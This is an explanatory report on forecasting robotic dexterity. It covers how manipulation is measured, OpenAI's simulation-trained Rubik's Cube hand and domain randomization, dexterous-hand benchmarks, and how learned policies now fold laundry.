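# Forecasting robotic dexterity and what it means for AI acting in the physical world

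## What robotic dexterity is and how it is measured

Robotic dexterity is a robot's ability to handle varied objects as skillfully as a human hand. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) cites a trade federation's count of five million industrial robots at work in 2025. Most of them repeat scripted motions in places that engineers arranged around them, and few robots of any kind could enter an unfamiliar kitchen and clear the table. How soon that changes affects which jobs machines can take over and how much an AI system could do in the physical world without human hands.

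### Basic terms

Roboticists often divide their field into locomotion, which is moving the robot itself, and manipulation, which is moving other things. Mason (2018), in *Toward Robotic Manipulation*, defines manipulation more broadly as "an agent's control of its environment through selective contact", which includes wiping and polishing. Manipulation in this sense means changing the position or state of objects by touching them.

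Roboticists define dexterity in different ways. Some use the word only for turning and shifting an object within the hand. Bicchi (2000), in *Hands for Dexterous Manipulation and Robust Grasping*, treated dexterity and a firm grasp as separate requirements. A suction cup, for example, can hold a box securely but do almost nothing else with it. In a blog post for the gripper maker Robotiq, an engineer who studied dexterity for a doctorate calls the word a moving goalpost with no standard definition. A broad definition is more useful for forecasting. In this report, dexterity means skill at manipulation that holds across many objects and tasks, including fine finger control and recovery from errors. By this definition, a robot that solves one puzzle very well but cannot pick up a sock is not dexterous.

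A robot arm's end effector is the device at its end, such as a suction cup, a two-finger gripper or a jointed hand. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a joint or mechanism can move. An arm needs six to put its gripper at any position and angle within reach. The Franka Panda, a common research arm, has seven, and the Unitree G1 humanoid has 29, according to *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026).

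A robot's policy is the program, now usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. *Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid maker Figure's account of its own system, describes a policy that takes in images from cameras in the head and palms, touch data from the fingertips, and readings from the robot's own joints. The policy then sends commands to every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers.

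Many policies learn from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes the usual method, in which someone steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a network learns from the recordings. Developers increasingly start from a robot foundation model, a policy pretrained on broad data, and adapt it with such recordings. People also use teleoperation simply to perform tasks, so a robot clearing a table under remote control is evidence of what its hardware can do, but not of what its policy can do.

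Transfer means success with objects, places or tasks that were absent from training. Physical autonomy is the ability of an AI system to produce physical results without people doing or directing the work. Some results need little dexterity because simple machines can produce them, but others would need a great deal. The extreme case is AI that maintains and expands its own machinery with no human labour.

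### Picking up a glass

To pick up a drinking glass, a robot with a two-finger gripper first has to find the glass and estimate its position. This is difficult because cameras mostly capture whatever is behind the glass, and depth sensors that rely on reflected light often measure it wrongly. The arm then has to move the gripper into place and align it with the glass. If the gripper opens to 10 cm and the glass is 8 cm wide, there is 1 cm to spare on each side. With a larger error, a finger knocks the glass over. Even with a smaller error, the fingers may close at an angle, so that the glass pivots when it leaves the table.

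Next, the hand has to apply the right contact force. Each finger presses inward with a force N, and friction at that contact can support at most μN, where μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the two surfaces grip. Two fingers can hold a glass of mass m against gravity g if 2μN ≥ mg, so each has to press with a force of at least mg/(2μ). For a glass and contents weighing 300 grams, with μ at 0.5, that is about 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.1, it is about 15. Lifting quickly raises the required force further, but pressing too hard breaks the glass. A camera gives only a rough estimate of the weight and friction.

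If the guess at grip force is too low, the glass slips. A person feels this in the fingertips and squeezes harder almost at once. A robot with tactile sensing, which measures contact, pressure or slip at its surface, can do something similar, but many robots lack it. Holson explains that some developers instead put a camera on the wrist, and the policy estimates force from how the rubber fingertips and the object deform. He found that this works much better than he expected. The method is harder to use with a glass than with a slice of bread, because only the rubber deforms.

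An error at any of these stages can end the attempt, though Berman and colleagues note that it can usually be corrected. To recover, the robot must detect the failure, and the task must still be possible. A robot can open its fingers and try again after missing a standing glass, but not after dropping and breaking it. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a Chinese article on tests in homes, one of Figure's robots missed an object, changed its angle and tried again.

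### Why navigation is more forgiving

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, also uses a glass to explain why robots are so much better at moving through spaces than at handling objects. A robot can usually be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Crossing a room also doesn't require managing contact forces, and movement skills learned in simulation carry over to real robots more dependably than handling skills do.

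Errors in grasping also tend to change a robot's surroundings more than errors in navigation do. A robot that drifts off course in a corridor sees the drift in its next camera image and steers back, leaving the corridor unchanged. A robot that misjudges its grasp on a glass pushes the glass, so the correction starts from a new and often worse position. Locomotion is not always more forgiving than grasping, however. Berman and colleagues found that tiny mistakes can topple a legged robot unless something corrects them immediately.

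### Four measures and five levels

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks, 11 mainly involving manipulation and three navigation. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots. They judged each task by the robot that did it best, whatever its shape, and looked at reliability, speed compared with a human, cost, and transfer.

Reliability is the success rate together with how the robot fails. Measuring it is laborious because somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt, and even 300 attempts in a row without a failure establish only that the failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a less laborious approach, in which volunteers compare two policies at a time. A buyer can use the resulting ranking to see which policy is better,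 but not whether it is good enough.

Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as a person to do a task. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot working 20 hours a day makes up for this. That is roughly right for a robot at a third of human speed, which would do 6.7 hours of human work in that time, a little less than a shift. A robot at a tenth of human speed would do only two hours of human work. Slowness still matters in a factory, but much less in a home whose owner is out.

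Cost includes the price of the robot, which for the humanoids in the Epoch report ranges from $13,500 for a Unitree G1 to $130,000 for Figure's robot. Salvador points out that it also includes maintenance, supervision and time spent correcting failures. Transfer is the measure that developers report least often. A factory robot can sometimes work without it because the owner can keep the surroundings fixed, but a household robot has to handle changes such as new pans.

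With these measures Rivière and Denain placed each task on one of five levels.

| Level | Meaning | Manipulation tasks at this level, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
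| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities work in controlled settings with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use, limited in place or scope | None |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value, at the safety and quality the field requires | Picking varied items in warehouses |

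All three navigation tasks (carrying a person through a building, delivering food, inspecting things underwater) were at the top two levels, while ten of the eleven manipulation tasks were lower. The levels depend on how the tasks are defined. Cooking included learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, while warehouse picking required over 99% reliability but let the robot work in a warehouse designed for it. Rivière and Denain acknowledge that their cooking task has a harder standard than furniture assembly, so the table is a poor guide to how hard the hand movements themselves are.

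Overall, they found that autonomy works where the environment is controlled or tolerates errors, and works poorly elsewhere. They identified transfer to new tasks and settings as the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations used robots fine-tuned for one task in one setting, and they advised readers not to assume transfer unless somebody had shown it. Laundry and tidying were partial exceptions.

### What later evidence changes

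Robots seem to have become more reliable at skills they have practised. In April, the robotics company Generalist announced a model that reaches 99% reliability, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how well the model would do in rooms it has never been in.

The best evidence on that question comes from Figure, which in September tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were new to it. The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels, and Salvador gives their completion rate as 56%. A model with the same task training, but without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, had a rate of 9%. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that partial completion earned no credit and that a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. Figure ran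 the test itself, and the robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. Even so, the difference between 9% and 56% is good evidence that broad pretraining improves transfer, because the company held the other training conditions constant.

Robot policies still perform much worse outside familiar conditions. In *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), towel folding succeeded 67% of the time on the robot and in the workspace that supplied the training data, but 43% when the robot, the workspace or the placement of objects changed. Different training appears able to prevent some of this loss. In *Breaking the Vision-Action Shortcut* (2026), a baseline policy moved an egg from a pan to a bowl in 52% of trials, but in 30% under new lighting and 20% with distracting objects nearby. A different training method kept the rate at 90% or above in all three conditions,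 though new lighting is a mild change compared with a new task. Standard benchmark scores also do not reliably separate generalization from pattern matching, according to *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026).

Commercial practice supports the same conclusion. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which opened one of the leading robot foundation models to outside developers in October, describes a loop that recurred across applications: collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to collect next. Customers would not need this loop if transfer were solved. Dream Labs, a newer company, claims in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) that its model controls unfamiliar robots on unfamiliar tasks without fine-tuning, but a launch announcement is weak evidence of how often that works.

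Epoch's finding therefore still holds, but less strongly. Developers now measure transfer more often and have raised it substantially on a few chores. But 56% is far below the more than 90% reliability that Rivière and Denain thought would open a large consumer market for robots that fold laundry and clean.

### How small errors add up

A long task is more likely to fail than any one of its steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time at 99% per step, and a 20-step task about 36% of the time at 95%. In Figure's living-room test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. A robot that handles each toy correctly 96% of the time would clear 14 of them in about 56% of attempts, which happens to equal the company's average over its three chores. To finish 50 steps 99% of the time,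 a robot that can't recover from errors would need to succeed at each step about 99.98% of the time.

Recovery greatly improves these odds, so a robot that retries well can outperform one with a better first grasp. Suppose the robot detects every failed step, can undo the damage and gets one more try. The chance of passing a step then rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)², or from 95% to 99.75%, and the 20-step task succeeds about 95% of the time instead of 36%. If only half the failures allow a second try, the task succeeds about 59% of the time.

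Retries probably help less than the formula suggests, because failures are not independent. A policy that misreads the edge of a glass once is likely to misread it again from the same angle. Retries also take time, and some errors can't be retried. Rivière and Denain give the example of cooking, where timing makes mistakes unrecoverable. In a warehouse, the robot can call a person for help, which allows the task to be finished but makes it more expensive.

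### Four claims that forecasts confuse

A filmed demonstration shows that a robot did something once, perhaps after many failed takes. It may not even show that the robot's policy did it. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, warns that a person with a remote control or a preprogrammed routine is usually behind staged videos of humanoids.

To claim a reliable skill, a developer needs to count successes, failures and every human intervention over many attempts. BMW's pilot with a Figure humanoid comes closer to this than any video. Salvador reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours. It worked behind added safety barriers, on one job in one plant, so the record is not evidence that the skill transfers. Showing transfer requires a new count with objects, places or tasks that training did not include,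 and it helps to know which of these changed. Figure's 56% is a claim about new homes and new objects, not new chores.

Profitable use at scale is a separate matter, since it depends on price and the cost of alternatives. Warehouse picking shows that robots can be profitable at scale without transfer, and even impressive transfer does not guarantee profit. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that investors value for what its models may eventually do.

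A robot can take many years to go from demonstration to product. Holson recalls that Waymo's self-driving cars were on the roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024. Household robots may need less time because a towel-folding arm is less likely to kill someone than a car is, though how much less time is unknown.

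## Training a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube

In October 2019 the AI company OpenAI showed a humanlike robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom, had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was so hard to control. OpenAI's contribution was a new policy for controlling the hand, trained entirely in simulation.

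Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) explain in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that an ordinary program called the Kociemba solver computed the sequence of turns. The policy, a neural network, learned only the finger movements needed to make each turn without dropping the cube. A second network estimated the cube's position from three cameras.

### From a block to a cube

Nearly all of the work on OpenAI's Rubik's Cube project went into getting from the simulator to the real hand. According to the company's own account, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the project began in May 2017, and a simulated hand could solve the cube by July. A year later the real hand could still only turn a block, and it took more than another year to solve the cube.

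*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes Dactyl, OpenAI's system for the block stage. The researchers placed a block on the hand's palm and gave the policy a target orientation. Each time the block came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, they counted a success and set a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, got stuck for 80 seconds or reached 50 successes. The median was 50 successes in simulation and 13 on the real hand, where ten trials ranged from 1 to 50.

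The cube required two kinds of movement: turning the top face by 90 degrees, and flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. Akkaya and colleagues tested their best policy ten times on the same sequence of 26 turns and 17 flips. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as difficult as solving it. It completed all 43 movements in two trials. In six trials it completed at least 22, enough to solve a cube that needs 15 turns. OpenAI announced these results as success rates of 20% and 60%.

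Both rates come from a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the system had to estimate the angles from camera images, it reached the halfway mark in two trials out of ten and never finished. With only ten trials, two successes are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. If all 43 movements were equally hard and independent, a 20% success rate would imply about 96% reliability per movement.

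### Trial and error in a simulator

The policy learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. For the block, the reward at each step was dₜ − dₜ₊₁, where d is the angle between the block's current and target orientations, so the reward for any turn towards the target was positive. Reaching the target added 5, and dropping the block subtracted 20. About twelve times a second, the policy chose how far to move each joint.

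Training a policy to control a robot hand takes millions of attempts, too many for a real hand, which is slow and often breaks. OpenAI's computers could generate about two years of simulated experience per hour. But a policy trained in a simulator learns to rely on the simulator's inaccuracies. OpenAI's simulator treated the fingertips as rigid and turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand has soft contacts and pulls its joints with tendons. A policy trained in the unmodified simulator had a median of zero successes on the real hand.

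OpenAI's remedy was domain randomization, which means training across many variations of the simulator. Let λ stand for one setting of all the uncertain physical quantities, such as masses, frictions and delays, and let R(θ, λ) be the expected total reward under that setting for a policy with network weights θ. Ordinary training maximises R(θ, λ₀) for a single best guess λ₀, while domain randomization maximises the average, E[R(θ, λ)], with λ drawn from a distribution P. In the block experiment, masses ranged under P from 0.5 to 1.5 times their measured values, and surface friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times. The simulator also delayed the policy's commands, added noise to them and pushed the block with small random forces. A policy that does well across these variations has a fair chance of working on the real hand, even though none of them matches it exactly.

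The simulator held most of these quantities constant within each attempt, so a policy with memory could infer early in the attempt what kind of hand and block it had. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that, after five seconds of handling, they could predict from the network's internal memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average with 80% accuracy. A policy without memory had a median of 3.5 successes on the real hand, compared with 13 for the policy with memory.

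With randomization, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience instead of three. Randomization was just as necessary for training the network that tracked the cube from camera images. Without it, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality, compared with 6.5 and 7.8 degrees when it was used.

### Automatic domain randomization

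Somebody still had to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, the policy fails on the real hand, and if they are too wide, it never learns the task. In 2018 the team spent months tuning them by hand, and the result was fragile. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 block policy on their updated equipment, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0.

Their solution, automatic domain randomization, widens the ranges as the policy improves:

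1. Training begins in a single environment, with every quantity set to a value calibrated on the real robot. The lower and upper limits of each range are therefore the same.
2. The algorithm picks one quantity at random, such as friction, and sets it to its current lower or upper limit. It draws all the others from their current ranges.
3. The policy attempts the task in this environment, and the algorithm records how well it did at that limit.
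4. After enough attempts, the algorithm averages the results. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the limit inwards.
5. The algorithm repeats this for other quantities and limits, while the policy also trains in environments drawn from the current ranges.

By the end of training, the simulated cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. The team hypothesized that no fixed set of movements would work across such a wide range, so the network would have to learn to adapt during each attempt.

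The method clearly helped with the block. With equal training time, the automatic version averaged 13.3 successes on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for the manual version. On the cube, equal training produced averages of only 3.8 and 1.8. The later increase to 26.8 came from months of further training on a larger scale, during which the team also kept improving the simulator and the network. Training totaled roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, so the amount of training probably explains much of the result.

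### Why contact is hard to simulate

Friction is difficult to simulate because a slightly wrong friction coefficient can lead the simulator to predict a firm grip where the real object slips. Soft materials make this harder because the contact area changes as a fingertip deforms. Small details of shape matter too. Dactyl sometimes got stuck because the block's edge caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have.

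Sensors can be even harder to simulate than objects. The touch sensors in the Shadow hand's fingertips measured fluid pressure, but their readings also varied with temperature and air pressure. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not model this well, so they left the sensors out, and the cube policy did not use touch either. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) still lists touch simulation, motor modelling and contact physics as the obstacles to transferring skills that depend on force.

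An experiment in *DexArena* (Ping, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how sensitive contact is to small differences, even entirely in simulation. The researchers recorded people controlling simulated hands, then replayed the same commands from the same starting positions in the same simulator. Replays of opening and closing things succeeded 98% of the time, but replays of insertion and assembly succeeded only 65% of the time. Tiny differences in the contact calculations had built up until, for example, a plug missed its socket. A policy that uses sensor feedback can correct some of this drift, but it has much more to correct when the simulator's physics is also wrong.

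Softness can sometimes help, though. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) describes a flexible, tendon-driven arm controlled by policies trained in a rigid-body simulator. The real arm grasped objects in 16 of 21 trials and operated a switch in 18 of 23, slightly better than in simulation, partly because its flexible body absorbed small errors. The robot was not a hand, and its tasks did not involve turning an object between fingers.

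Before Dactyl, other researchers had used domain randomization to transfer both walking and grasping from simulation to relatively simple robots. Walking has since become more dependable than grasping, probably because a walking robot mainly needs an accurate model of its own body, which engineers can measure once, and of its feet meeting the ground. A hand often has to handle a new object whose weight and friction nobody has measured, and it touches that object at several points that keep changing.

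### Recent results on physical hands

Researchers still train robot hands in simulation. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) calls reinforcement learning in simulation "the workhorse" for turning objects within the hand, a task for which human demonstrations are hard to provide. *DeXtreme* (2022) performed OpenAI's block task in an open laboratory, without the cage of cameras OpenAI had used.

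Grasping now transfers fairly well from simulation to real robots. In *DexFormer 2.0* (2026), a policy trained in simulation controlled a real arm using two depth cameras, with no further training on the robot. It attempted to grasp five objects five times with each of two hands, and a scripted routine then carried the object to a basket. The policy succeeded in 23 of 25 trials with the LEAP hand, which had been part of training, and in 17 of 25 with the Revo3 hand, which the original simulation policy had never controlled.

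*Video2Sim2Real* (2026) reports a higher success rate on a wider set of skills. The system takes a single video of a person doing a task and practises it in simulation. On a real robot, it succeeded in an average of 95.7% of trials across seven tasks, while a version that used reinforcement learning only for the fingers succeeded in 16 of 35 trials. But each test moved the object only a little from its usual position, so the 95.7% measures reliability on a practised skill.

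Turning an object in the hand remains much harder. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports ten trials per policy of cube reorientation on a real LEAP hand. The best policy averaged 2.0 successes before the cube fell, even though the researchers had calibrated the simulator to their hardware and randomized it. The skill is still not routine eight years after Dactyl, although Dactyl's average of 18.8 is not directly comparable because it came from a different hand and set-up.

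Developers can also mix simulated and real data. In *DEXTERA* (2026), the best policy trained only in simulation succeeded 56.5% of the time on average, and adding a limited number of real demonstrations raised this to 67.5%, with 20 physical trials per condition. Simulation alone may be enough for simpler pick-and-place work without a multi-fingered hand. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), the main policies learned from simulated data and outperformed a leading policy trained on large amounts of real data, with 120 real trials per policy.

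### Long and precise tasks in simulated benchmarks

Simulators are also useful for testing, since a computer can reset a scene instantly. Three benchmarks from 2026 test policies that control simulated hands on everyday or industrial tasks. Most of these policies learned from recorded human demonstrations, typically 50 to 100 per task, so a company with far more data might do better. The scores also don't directly measure how real robots perform.

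The policies do worst on tasks that demand precision. *DexVerse* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies on 19 of its 100 tasks, and the best two averaged 34%. None of the four ever pushed a T-shaped block into its target position or slid open a utility knife. In *DexJoCo* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the best average was 54% over 11 tasks, or 59% after longer training on the two-handed ones, but no policy exceeded 10% on assembly. In DexArena, policies trained with one common method picked up a charger 92% of the time but plugged it in only 16% of the time.

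Changes in appearance also reduce performance, though much less for some policies than for others. Wang and colleagues found that the best average fell to 40% when the camera, lighting and table surface varied. When Ping and colleagues moved their policies to three unfamiliar kitchens, a policy trained by reinforcement learning with help from demonstrations fell from 54% to 18%, while π0.5, a robot foundation model from Physical Intelligence, fell only from 52% to 49%. The smaller drop for π0.5 fits the evidence from Figure's home tests that broad pretraining improves transfer.

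Long tasks are where the policies fail almost completely. DexArena has ten tasks of two to five stages each, and the best policy averaged 61% on single stages. On whole tasks the best average was 1.2%, and nearly every other result was zero. (Ping and colleagues had not yet verified the results for π0.5 on six of the ten tasks.)

Robot policies can fail at a whole task more often than their success rates on its separate stages would imply. In the meal preparation task, one method's policies opened the lunch box in 100% of attempts, placed the bread in 88% and scooped the tomato in 44%. If the stages were independent, the whole task would succeed about 39% of the time, but the same policies run one after another succeeded in none of 50 attempts. Each single-stage test began from a suitable position, while in the whole task each later stage began wherever the previous one had left the hand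 and the objects. The policies probably had little practice with such positions. If so, training on the transitions between stages could help more than further practice on each stage.

### What the cube predicted

OpenAI wrote in 2019 that training a hand for complex manipulation "lays the foundation for general-purpose robots". This has held up reasonably well as a prediction about method. Randomized simulation became a standard way to train robot hands, and it works for grasping as well as for turning blocks and cubes.

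The cube was much weaker evidence of general dexterity than it looked. A Rubik's Cube is hard for fingers to manipulate, but its shape is known, success is easy to define, and a program can supply the whole plan. Few household chores have any of these advantages. The policy kept working when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, although they did not count successes. But these were disturbances to one familiar task. Dactyl had already shown signs in 2018 that its skill was narrow. It needed further training to handle an eight-sided prism, then had a median of only 5 successes with it, and it never managed more than a few rotations in a row with a ball.

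The narrow skill of solving a cube with a robot hand has become far more reliable. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that a real hand completed about 99% of 300 attempted turns and solved all ten scrambled cubes, averaging a little over two minutes each. These were the smaller 2×2×2 cubes, and the hand could use a table to adjust its grip.

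## Teaching robots to fold laundry from demonstrations

In 2010 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot to fold towels it had never handled before. Maitin-Shepard and Cusumano-Towner (2010) report that it folded all 50 towels it was given one at a time, as well as a pile of five. But each towel took about 25 minutes, and the video of the robot runs at 50 times normal speed, as Torrone notes in *Towel folding robot*.

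Reliable towel folding is not new, since fifty successes in a row imply, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 6%. Robots have since become faster and able to fold more kinds of garments, and most of this progress has come from learned policies. Unlike OpenAI's cube policy, these policies learn mainly from recordings of people controlling real robots. Laundry folding is also a standard milestone in surveys of AI researchers' forecasts.

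### Why cloth is hard to model

Six numbers fully describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a T-shirt can take countless shapes, and even a coarse model that treats it as a net of 1,000 points needs 3,000 numbers. When the shirt lies in a heap, a camera captures only the outer layer.

A program that plans a fold needs the cloth's shape, and it also has to predict how the cloth will move, which depends on its weight, its stiffness and the friction between its layers. Engineers could measure these properties for one towel, but not for everything in a laundry basket.

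The Berkeley approach solved only a convenient case of handling flexible objects, although Ness (2010) wrote at the time that it had solved the problem. The program looked for corners and had the robot regrasp the towel until it held two neighbouring ones. Any rectangle of cloth held that way hangs in nearly the same shape, so the robot can then fold it with a mostly scripted motion. A T-shirt has a collar and sleeves instead of four corners, and it may be inside out. A programmer would need new rules for each kind of garment and for many of the states it can be in.

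### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning replaces these rules with recordings of teleoperation, so nobody has to describe the cloth. The recordings capture the camera images, the joint angles and the operator's commands many times a second. Training adjusts the policy's network weights to make the operator's commands as probable as possible, by maximizing E[log π(a | o, ℓ)]. Here o is what the robot's sensors recorded, ℓ is the instruction (such as "fold the shirt"), a is the operator's next command, π(a | o, ℓ) is the probability that the policy assigns to that command, and E is the average over all recordings.

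*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes how Physical Intelligence applied this on a large scale. The company pretrained a model on about 10,000 hours of its own demonstrations, covering 68 tasks on seven kinds of robot, together with public data from 22 robots. Laundry was overrepresented, so the company weighted each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is the number of samples. A combination with 100 times as much data therefore counts only about seven times as much. The company then fine-tuned the model for individual tasks on cleaner recordings, using about 5 hours for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest.

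Pretraining uses messier data with plenty of mistakes and corrections, so the policy can learn to recover from errors. A policy trained only on that data would be slow and clumsy, so the second stage uses careful demonstrations. These contain few mistakes and would give the policy little chance to learn recovery if used alone.

Pretraining seems to help. Black and colleagues found that it sometimes doubled the score on new tasks compared with training the same network from scratch, although they ran only ten trials per task. Better evidence comes from the Toyota Research Institute, which compared a pretrained model with models trained for a single task over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. Rivière and Denain report that the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks.

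Small mistakes compound in robots trained by imitation, and more demonstrations only partly fix this. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) explains that a small mistake, such as slightly misplacing the gripper, puts the robot in a situation a little unlike those in the training data, which makes the policy more likely to make a larger mistake.

Suppose a fold takes 200 seconds and the policy chooses a new movement every half second, making 400 decisions, and that it errs in 0.1% of them while the situation is familiar. The average attempt would contain 0.4 mistakes if each mistake left the rest of the attempt unaffected, but about 70 if the first mistake made every later decision wrong. Real policies fall between the two, depending on how well they recover.

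### From camera images to movements

Physical Intelligence's models are vision-language-action models, each built on a network that already handles images and text. π0 uses PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and adds a network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", to produce movements. It takes in two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. It outputs a chunk of the next 50 actions, each a set of commands to the joints and grippers.

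At 50 actions per second, a chunk of 50 actions covers one second. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues had their robots perform only 15 or 25 of those actions before switching to a new chunk, so that the policy could respond to how the cloth had moved.

If half the operators fold the left sleeve first and half fold the right, an action expert that outputs the average of their movements will reach for the middle of the shirt. Flow matching, which is related to the method behind many image generators, avoids this by training the network to turn random noise into one plausible chunk of actions.

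In training, a computer takes a recorded chunk A, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

X = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the mixture is real movement. The network v receives X, τ and the observation o, which here includes the instruction. Its output should be the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded chunk, A − ε. The loss to minimize is the average squared error:

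L(θ) = E[‖v(X, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, ‖·‖² for the sum of squared differences over all the numbers in the chunk, and E for the average over recordings, noise and values of τ. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their own procedure for generating movements works only with A − ε.)

To generate a movement, the robot's computer starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and takes ten steps, each adding 0.1 × v to the current chunk. Suppose one number in the chunk should be 0.8 and its starting noise is −0.4. The correct v for that number is 1.2, so each step adds 0.12, and ten steps reach 0.8. When there are two good ways to fold, some draws of noise lead to the left sleeve and others to the right, but few end in between.

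### Practice on real robots

Reinforcement learning can correct errors that remain after imitation learning, because the policy practises in the situations its own mistakes create. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Recap, in which robots attempt the task with the current policy and people label each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over after a mistake and demonstrates how to recover.

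Such corrections fix large mistakes but do little to improve speed or finesse, so Recap also uses the attempts in which nobody intervened. The hard part is identifying which of several thousand actions mattered. In Physical Intelligence's example, a robot struggles to fit the handle of an espresso machine into place because it gripped the handle at the wrong angle much earlier.

Recap addresses this with a value function, a second network that predicts how many steps remain until success. Every step has a reward of −1, so the value V(o) of a situation o is minus the number of remaining steps, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. The advantage of a stretch of N steps measures whether it went better than expected:

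advantage = −N + V(o after) − V(o before)

Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If it instead drops a sleeve during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 3,200, the advantage is −250.

Each action then gets a positive label if its advantage is above a threshold and a negative label otherwise, except that operators' corrections always count as positive. The policy trains on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the policy always receives the positive label. Amin and colleagues compared Recap with two established reinforcement learning methods on the same laundry data, and the robot completed far more folds per hour with Recap than with either.

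The gains were large for the amount of practice. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unaided attempts raised successful folds per hour by 50%. On a harder laundry task, practice more than doubled successful folds per hour and roughly halved failures. In another test, the shirt started in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly, and a fold counted only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

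These robots needed far less practice than OpenAI's cube policy, mainly because they started from a policy that could already fold. People still have to label the outcomes, reset the scene and step in after mistakes during practice. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a faster method that speeds up precise tasks with a few hours of data.

### How well robots fold now

Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% of the time on harder items such as jeans. The 75% probably wasn't measured on jeans, because the company's test of harder laundry measured success on button-up shirts, which it considered among the most difficult of 11 types of item. A T-shirt counted as a success if the robot took it from a basket, then flattened, folded and stacked it within 200 seconds. The limit for a button-up shirt was 500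 seconds. Both tests took place in the setting where the robots had practised.

There is less evidence about how well robots fold laundry in new surroundings. A robot with the same kind of training folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Physical Intelligence says the robot folded 50 different items, or roughly one every two and a half minutes. This is good evidence that the training transfers to new garments and a new room, but one run in one home is too little to establish a success rate. Figure's test in 30 homes was broader, though its only laundry task was folding towels.

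Dyna Robotics has the best record of sustained work, though on simpler items. Rivière and Denain report that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention, which implies about five failures. They put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's. That looks too high, because the robot averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds, which would mean a person takes about a minute per napkin, and people are surely faster than that.

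Dyna's robots have also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients over three months, with 99% passing quality checks, which implies about 2,000 failures. Towels for businesses are uniform, but a later Dyna model folds around 40 shirts an hour in varied fabrics and sizes.

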